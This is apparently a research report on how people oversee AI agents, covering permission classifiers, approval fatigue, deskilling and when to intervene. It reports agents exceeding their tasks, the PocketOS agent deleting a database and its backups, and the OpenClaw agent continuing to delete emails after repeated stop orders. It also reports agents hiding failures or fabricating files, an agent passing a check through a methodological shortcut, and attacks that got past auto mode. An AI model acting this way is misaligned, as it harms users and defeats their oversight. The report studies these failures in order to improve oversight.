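*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, the scope or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Its classifier blocked 29.7% of the overreaching actions it reviewed, but also 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The classifier therefore couldn't tell the two apart in this test (its signal-detection score, d′, was about zero).

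Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to a different workload, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Even so, a person has the greatest advantage when a request is unclear, because the user knows what they meant. Users can also reduce the problem by stating in advance what the agent is permitted to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never exceeded its task when the instructions included such a statement, but exceeded it 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed the statement from the same scenarios.

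*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm an automated check prevents. In 682 coding tasks where an agent could easily do damage while carrying out a legitimate request, the agent caused harm in 19.7% with no approval step and in 14.8% with Anthropic's auto mode. On a further 102 tasks designed to hide the harm, the rates were 71.6% and 62.7%. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so the study tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. It also did not compare auto mode with human reviewers.

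Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's classifier with a different check, keeping the same agent and reviewing model. The new check first runs each command in an isolated environment, reports what changed to the reviewing model, and undoes the command if the model rejects the changes. Harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second. Much of auto mode's poor result therefore came from the information available to the reviewer, which developers can improve. The method suits commands whose effects stay on one computer, because an email or a payment can't be undone in the same way.

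Another kind of test measures which actions a check would allow if the agent proposed them. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 97 everyday tasks, such as adjusting a standing order after a landlord's notice of a rent increase, and presented each check with actions that the task did not require. Serious actions, such as sending money to a stranger, counted for up to 27 times as much in the score as trivial ones, such as looking up the account balance. With this weighting, auto mode allowed about 30% of the unneeded actions, while four research systems allowed 8–13%.

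Because they were stricter, the research systems refused between 5% and 40% of the actions that a task could legitimately include, whereas auto mode refused at most 2.5%. Auto mode's criterion strongly favours approval, which is understandable in a product whose users tend to switch off whatever interrupts them. The comparison is slightly inexact because Claude did not propose every action that Sharma and colleagues wanted to test, so auto mode's score covers a smaller set.

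Results on deliberate attacks depend on who designs the attacks. In a pilot by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic acted on the findings. Anthropic also commissioned a test from another firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger defeated auto mode in 60–80% of a handful of attempts, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

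The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people for approval. He notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limit still protects the user when both the automated reviewer and the person get a decision wrong.

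### Reviewing what matters most

Anthropic set out to show that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, but its engineers call it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action before approving it. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Anthropic suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Trębacz and colleagues do not regard OpenAI's version as a guarantee of security, or as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

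Some users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who often has three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews code on his behalf and the work touches other teams, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. The experiment with 1,053 testers didn't examine this arrangement. Its participants faced a stream of prompts they hadn't asked for, about code that wasn't theirs, so their 13.6% catch rate is a poor guide to how carefully he reads.

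## The case for designing agents around the people who oversee them

The engineer at Nuro chose which code reviews to read closely, and he knows what a bad one looks like. According to a third view of oversight, people without these advantages miss errors because of how companies build and deploy agents, and users now carry a burden that belongs largely to those companies.

### The work that automation leaves behind

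The argument is older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automating an industrial plant changes its operators' work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operators the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs become harder because the operators no longer run the plant themselves.

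A skilled operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may take over like a beginner. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has no time to do that. Alarms also tend to signal unusual problems, which take more skill to handle than normal operation.

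Watching is no easier. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The computer has usually been installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, and it makes them faster than the operator can check them, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

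She also reported the criticism that giving each job to whichever does it better, person or machine, ignores how the person is supposed to stay skilled and motivated. This criticism applies to the case for users correcting their agents where the agents are weak. She agreed that people need automatic alarms for rare failures, but asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. The same question applies to automated checks on agents. In Anthropic's experiment, people rarely caught the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

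Bainbridge was writing about trained operators, many of whom had once done the job by hand. Many people who use agents never learned to do the agent's work themselves. Someone who has never written Python, for example, may never learn enough to judge the agent's code. Bainbridge foresaw a version of this problem, noting that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators and that later generations would not have those skills.

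### How tired users could make agents worse

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent pursues their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, safety and the likely consequences of each step. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The user approves more, practises the underlying task less, and gradually gets worse at telling when approval is a mistake. Developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, which doesn't reveal this decline.

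Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge described. Developers train models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by how users respond to them. If a tired user approves a bad plan and the developer counts the approval as a success, training rewards whatever made the plan easy to approve, such as a confident tone or a summary that leaves out awkward details. Later users then see smoother summaries and become less careful when they review plans.

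Suppose Ines's agent has a bad plan, which includes cancelling a room she has already paid for. Its summary of the plan can mention the cancellation or omit it. Suppose also that attentive users read the full plan and approve it 10% of the time, whichever summary they see. Tired users read only the summary, and approve the plan 60% of the time if the cancellation is mentioned and 95% of the time if it is omitted. If every user is attentive, omitting the cancellation doesn't change the approval rate. If 80% of them are tired, omitting it raises the approval rate from 50% to 78%. Training on those approvals would teach the agent to leave things out, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

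Mitchell and colleagues call this loop a potential one, and they cite evidence for its separate steps. In some of the research, people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. In other research, agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. This evidence does not show that careless approvals have made a deployed agent worse. Developers also increasingly train models on feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to correct agents, but it could also weaken the loop, which depends on human approvals.

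### Supervising agents in a biology lab

Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology team that tests whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, can do ordinary laboratory analysis. Samir Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent. The fieldwork adds detailed descriptions of what supervision involves for people who know their subject well.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reconstructed the agent's steps after the run. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but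 methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the shortcut could have produced a wrong answer that looked just as plausible.

Another task required the agent to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checks this kind of analysis with a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The plot exposes large errors but can miss small ones. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

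Passi and Singh use this case to illustrate live monitoring, although the team examines its agents' output and logs afterwards rather than watching them continuously. The case is therefore good evidence about which cues an expert would want on the screen, but little evidence about whether the expert would catch the error in time.

The team also disagreed about steering, meaning how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones supplied intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it generate more text, which cost more. Writing detailed instructions also takes the scientist's time, and if they are detailed enough, the scientist has already done the thinking that the agent was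 meant to do.

Passi and Singh argue that developers give users little help in knowing when to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. For example, the agent system Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Users who can't realistically follow such a record may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for such users.

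The fieldwork covers one lab, and the cases are examples chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often such errors occur. The biologists' difficulties are, if anything, more worrying because they had reference answers and time to investigate, which most users lack.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues list the conditions a person needs to intervene successfully. Most of those in the table below fall under what they call the overseer's capability, and the last concerns whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. The right-hand column applies each condition to Ines.

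| What the overseer needs | What it means | Ines's position |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Permission and access to change or stop the work | The accounts and the money are hers |
| **Skill** | Enough knowledge to carry out the intervention | She can rebook a flight, but couldn't correct a pension calculation |
| **Willingness** | A sense of responsibility and a view of which risks are acceptable | She cares about the trip, but used an agent to avoid the chore |
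| **Awareness of the situation** | A correct understanding of what is happening | She doesn't know that the agent has added a cancellation to its plan |
| **A feasible way to act** | An intervention that is available in time and worth its cost | A payment goes through in about a second |

Ines is free to intervene and, for this task, knows enough to do so. But she doesn't find out about the cancellation in time to prevent it, and only the agent's developer can change that. An employee, by contrast, might see exactly what an agent is doing wrong but not have permission to stop it.

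Gaube and colleagues also argue that one person watching in real time is often not enough. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report for one patient, while a safety officer looks for patterns across many patients and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Ines can correct the agent's work on her own trip. She has no way of knowing that it has cancelled other people's rooms, but its developer could find out.

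The researchers turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people officially shared the oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether filling those gaps leads people to catch more errors.

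### Do people lose the skill to oversee?

The main evidence that using AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

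Before AI support was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to test this.

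The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the fall in detection rates. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which may partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

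Another reason for doubt is that in the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did *with* AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. The gap could be due to chance. But randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something other than lost skill may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, because the doctors working without AI in those trials had already lost some of their skill.

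A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was no real improvement on their starting rate.

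This trial did not exactly replicate the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their unaided skill, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. They also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after doctors began using AI, but that study ran for three years, so improvement with experience could have hidden a loss. A 2026 literature review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

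Regular AI use may therefore weaken unaided performance, but this is far from established. The colonoscopy system only points things out to a doctor who still performs the whole examination. An agent takes over the task and leaves its user less practice, so there is more reason to expect a loss of skill. If expertise is what helps Claude Code users recover when a session goes wrong, losing it would make them less able to do so.

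### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, override, reverse or disregard the system's output.

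These requirements do not apply yet. The EU had planned to enforce most of its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but postponed them shortly before, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Even then, the rules probably won't help Ines, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary travel bookings.

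A law can require a company to put someone in charge of oversight, but that person may still be unable to do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people generally can't perform the oversight that such policies assign to them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility. Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

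Green wrote about government decisions, but his demand for evidence also applies to personal agents. A company that relied on permission prompts would have to report how many dangerous actions its users stop. Such prompts would be hard to defend as a safeguard, given the testers' catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. Anyone who proposes a better design would also have to provide evidence that it works.

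### Remedies for developers and deployers

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction to important decisions. An agent could ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation, or offer several options instead of a yes-or-no question. If Ines's agent had asked for the latest time she could land before showing any flights, she would probably have ruled out the one arriving at 13.10.

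Other remedies on their list save the user's attention. Developers can set firm limits on what an agent may do without approval, group related changes into one review, and have software check anything that doesn't need human judgment. This last idea brings Passi and Singh closer to supporters of automated checks than their criticism of current agents might suggest. They would also let users click on any part of a finished result to see the steps behind it.

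The remedies for organisations that deploy agents resemble those for other tiring and responsible jobs. Overseers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. Managers would choose people who know the subject and avoid setting targets that discourage careful reading. They could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and plant errors to see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Passi and Singh add that an organisation should make sure it will have access to an agent's records before adopting the agent, and decide in advance who may shut it down.

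Much of this doesn't apply to a personal agent. Ines has no manager to give her a break or colleague to take the next shift. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the overseer not benefit from the work being approved, but the user of a personal agent nearly always both oversees the work and benefits from it. For people like Ines, almost all the improvement would have to come from the developer.

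### Slower agents and untested designs

One objection is that people use agents to save time, and friction uses up some of it. Supporters of redesign largely accept this. Bainbridge wrote that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work at a pace they can follow, even when that is less efficient. Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Claude Code users who have written rules to avoid permission prompts might find ways to avoid better questions too, or switch to a competitor that doesn't ask any.

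The time friction takes depends on how often the agent applies it. If answering a careful question takes thirty seconds, answering one for each of the 720 actions that needed review in OpenAI's snapshot would take six hours, while answering one for each of ten irreversible actions would take five minutes. Limiting questions to those ten is safe only if the software can identify the actions that matter, and that is a version of the problem that automated checks face. If Ines's agent treated the hotel cancellation as routine, it would not ask her about it, however well its questions were designed.

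The lack of testing is a more serious weakness. Mitchell and colleagues drew remedies from research on automation, psychology and computer system design, added a few of their own, and called for studies to evaluate them in agents. Their recommendation to plant errors to monitor people's attention also conflicts with Bainbridge's warning that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it.

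Researchers could still settle much of the argument with an experiment using planted errors. They could give some users today's approval screen and others a redesigned one, plant the same errors in both, and compare catch rates, false alarms and time spent. Anthropic has shown that a company can run a planted-error experiment with more than a thousand people, but it compared people with a classifier rather than two designs for people.

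## When a person should intervene

Nobody can check everything an agent does, and supporters of all three positions accept this. Each position therefore depends on choosing the right actions for a person to check. A simple calculation helps with the choice. A review is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss avoided by stopping a wrong action, and c is the cost of the review in attention and delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces it to p × (1 − d) × L, so the review saves p × d × L on average.

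In this invented example, each review costs Ines $1 worth of time:

| Action | p | d | L | Average saving | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.01 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $10 | Yes |
| File rename | 0.001 | 0.5 | $5 | $0.0025 | No |
| Payment, with Ines barely looking | 0.01 | 0.05 | $2,000 | $1 | Breaks even |

If Ines reviewed 400 file renames, she would spend $400 worth of time to save $1. Reviewing a $2,000 payment is worthwhile only if she is attentive. When her catch rate falls to 5%, the review saves no more than it costs.

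Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but rough guesses are often enough. The payment review saves 4,000 times as much as the rename review, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five doesn't change either decision. Actions in between are harder to judge, and Ines might struggle to estimate the harm a tactless email to her sister would do.

The formula also leaves out the cost of needless objections, which belongs on the right-hand side with c. And it ignores how reviews affect each other, since approval fatigue lowers d. Suppose Ines reviews ten payments a month at a catch rate of 0.5, which saves $100. If she also spends $490 worth of time reviewing 490 file renames, and her catch rate drops to 0.05, the payment reviews save only $10.

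### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of weighing an interruption against its benefits is older than today's agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut read the message the user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment.

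Horvitz's method gives each option an expected utility, meaning its average value to the user given what the software knows. For going ahead, this is

expected utility = q × V(wanted) + (1 − q) × V(unwanted)

Here q is the probability, judging from the message, that the user wants an appointment. The two V terms are the values of going ahead when the user does and doesn't want one. Asking and doing nothing have matching formulas, and the software picks the option with the highest result. With these invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice works out as follows:

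| Option | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if not | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.25 | 0.8 | Below 25% |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 | 25–80% |
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 | Above 80% |

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If a needless question is worth only 0.4 instead of 0.6 because the user is concentrating on something else, asking is best only between 40% and about 73%. Horvitz also found that people took longer to be ready for help when the message was longer, so LookOut waited before offering it.

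LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since a wrong guess only opened an unwanted calendar. Agents can now make payments, and the harm from a wrong payment matters far more than the annoyance of a question. Horvitz's calculation has no separate term for a user who gives the wrong answer. The catch rate d adds one, which is needed because a question protects Ines only if she reads it well enough to say no when she should.

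Engineers often use a cruder version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent turn to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. This rule is easy to program, but it would interrupt Ines over a non-refundable $3 bus ticket, and it ignores whether she is currently able to judge the question.

The burden of a question also depends on what else is waiting for the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in existing records or request from the person. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there,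 the chance of success is 25% on the first search, 17% on the second and 10% on the third.

An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while it continues. But its question may delay a more urgent one from another agent. Wang and colleagues proved that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal. Their own method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. The model accounts for the demands on the person's attention but assumes that they always answer correctly.

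### Why irreversible actions come first

If Ines can undo a mistaken payment with $20 worth of effort, L is about $20 instead of $2,000, and reviewing the payment in advance saves only 10 cents on average. She can wait and check her bank statement. When an action can't be undone, reviewing it beforehand is her last chance to avoid the full loss.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a model made the classifications from limited context, and nearly half the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore earlier versions. The share would probably be higher for an agent that sends messages and spends money all day.

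It can also be hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent working for PocketOS, a small car rental software company, deleted the company's main database. Companies keep backups to recover from such losses, but the same command deleted the backups too. Anyone deciding whether that command needed approval would have had to know how the company's cloud provider stored its backups.

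### Why early plans come next

An early mistake about the goal affects every later step, so L for a plan includes all the work that depends on the plan. Reviewing the plan once also takes much less effort than reviewing each step. People seem to use this chance to intervene, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the value of a correction fades. The researchers removed a necessary piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it at a set point during the agent's run. The table covers short tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions, and gives the share that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent didn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use.

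| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks were so short that 10% of the way through was the first or second action. Correcting the goal at that point helped nearly as much as giving a complete instruction, but by 30% a correction had lost three-quarters of its value. Missing inputs mattered less at the start, perhaps because agents could discover some of them by exploring. Late information about inputs may even have done harm, but the groups were small (5 to 28 combinations of task and model), so differences of a few points could be chance.

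Some problems appear only after work begins, so reviewing the plan isn't enough. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with three to five gaps or contradictions that only a person could resolve. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of these problems when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. Ines's hotel cancellation was this kind of problem.

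It is probably best for a person to review the plan once, then be prompted before each irreversible action and before any important change to the plan. Prompts for important changes are the hardest to program, because the software has to recognise which changes are important.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users approve actions individually less often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action go ahead without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The data predates auto mode, so no automated check was reviewing actions in the user's place.

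Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. In this report's terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

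The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users don't simply stop watching, but it doesn't show that they watch more skilfully. People who approve every action can correct Claude when it asks for permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let Claude act without approval. If the share of turns without approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9%, even though nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. Anthropic has not published the two rates separately, so the real rates could be quite different.

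People also interrupt for a mix of reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or add context in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. That may be enough intervention if Claude is nearly always doing well, or it may be far too little.

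Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The study also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it was published averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more confident or more impatient from the start.

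Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with employees intervening less because Claude needed less help. But Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded, so work containing a mistake that neither it nor the employee noticed would have counted as a success.

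To tell skill from habit, researchers would need to know whether interruptions follow real mistakes, and how many mistakes pass without one. They could plant the same errors in agents' work for new and experienced users and compare the share each group catches. If experienced users caught a larger share while approving fewer actions, their lighter supervision would be a skill. If they caught a smaller share, their extra interruptions would mostly be a result of no longer approving each action.

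### How often the agent stops itself

The same study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent using Horvitz's calculation would do roughly the same, since it is less likely to know what the user wants when the task is complicated.

Few of these stops protected the user from a dangerous action. Claude stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to gather test results or other diagnostic information 21% of the time, and to seek approval before acting only 11% of the time. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A count of its questions leaves out the times when it should have asked and didn't.

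### Predicting when people will step in

If an agent could predict when its user would want to intervene, the user wouldn't have to watch all the time. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected data for this purpose in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks using CowPilot, the browser extension in which the agent shows each step before taking it. Everyone did the same 10 tasks, such as finding a flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and chose the other 10 themselves. The dataset contains 400 tasks and more than 4,200 actions.

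People stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to help with awkward parts of websites. Some discovered a preference only while watching, so reviewing a plan would not have caught it. For example, a person might ask for toothpaste and think of a brand only when the agent picks the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four types. *Hands-off* users rarely intervened. *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. *Hands-on* users intervened often and sometimes returned control to the agent. *Collaborative* users intervened selectively and earlier, and nearly always returned control. The study had only 20 participants, all aged between 20 and 30, and the researchers set the number of types in advance, so the types are better seen as a description of this group than as a finding about users in general.

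They then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. Users had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test. The counts below are derived from the rates the researchers published.

| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% |
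| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% |

The paper's main result is an improvement of 61.4–63.4 percentage points in accuracy. Gemma's gain came mostly from predicting fewer interventions, because the untrained model had predicted one at nearly every step. After training, Gemma was exactly as accurate as a program that never predicts an intervention, and it missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. It was still more useful than that program, since half of the interventions it predicted did occur, compared with 15% for a program that predicts one at every step.

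Whether Gemma or Gemini did better depends on how much harm a missed intervention does compared with a false alarm. Gemini correctly predicted 13 more interventions but raised 66 more false alarms, about five for each extra success. That is worthwhile if missing an intervention does more harm than asking five needless questions, as it would before a large payment, but not when the agent is looking up the weather. A predictor can't distinguish these cases unless it takes the stakes into account.

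For the user test, Guo and colleagues built an agent that asks the user only when the model predicts that they will intervene. Only four of the original 20 participants accepted an invitation to return, so the researchers recruited 12 new people. Ratings on six questions about control, effort and usefulness averaged 36.8% higher than CowPilot's earlier ratings. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the agent had saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

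These results show that people preferred fewer interruptions. The study collected opinions but did not measure whether more errors got through, so it doesn't show that the agent interrupted at the right times. The researchers also compared two mostly different groups of people, without random assignment.

A deeper problem with training an agent to predict interventions is that it learns when people do step in, which may not be when they should. If Ines never checks arrival times, a model trained on her behaviour will learn that she doesn't need to see them. The method works well for preferences, where the user's reaction is almost by definition the right answer, but much less well for safety, unless the training data comes from unusually careful people.

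### Whether people can act in time

A person can notice a mistake immediately and still fail to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, a personal agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and her messages to the agent. At 6.00 pm she asked what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6.01, told it to stop at 6.02, and repeated the order in capital letters at 6.03. The agent kept deleting, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. She wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she shut down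 every process on the machine.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) says the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails. Both rely on what Yue posted, but she had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, and she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

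Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a conversation that has become too long for the model. Compaction removed her instruction to wait. She believed that she was in the loop, but her oversight depended entirely on that instruction staying in the agent's memory. If the email software had blocked deletions without her approval, compaction would have made no difference.

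She had also misjudged p from her testing. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a practice inbox, so her estimate was reasonable, but that inbox was too small to trigger the failure.

The case also shows that the catch rate d is the chance that the person notices a mistake multiplied by the chance that they can then stop it. If a user notices 90% of wrong deletions but can stop only 10% of those in time, the catch rate is 9%. More vigilance could raise it to 10% at most, whereas a stop button that worked 90% of the time would raise it to 81%.

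Even a perfect stop button can't interrupt damage done in a single step. The PocketOS agent destroyed the database and its backups with one command, and the whole episode took nine seconds. On-the-loop supervision offers almost no protection against actions like this, and only a limit set beforehand or an approval that the software enforces can help. Live monitoring works better for damage that builds up gradually, such as an agent rewriting one file after another in the wrong style.

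### Whether agents can choose when to ask

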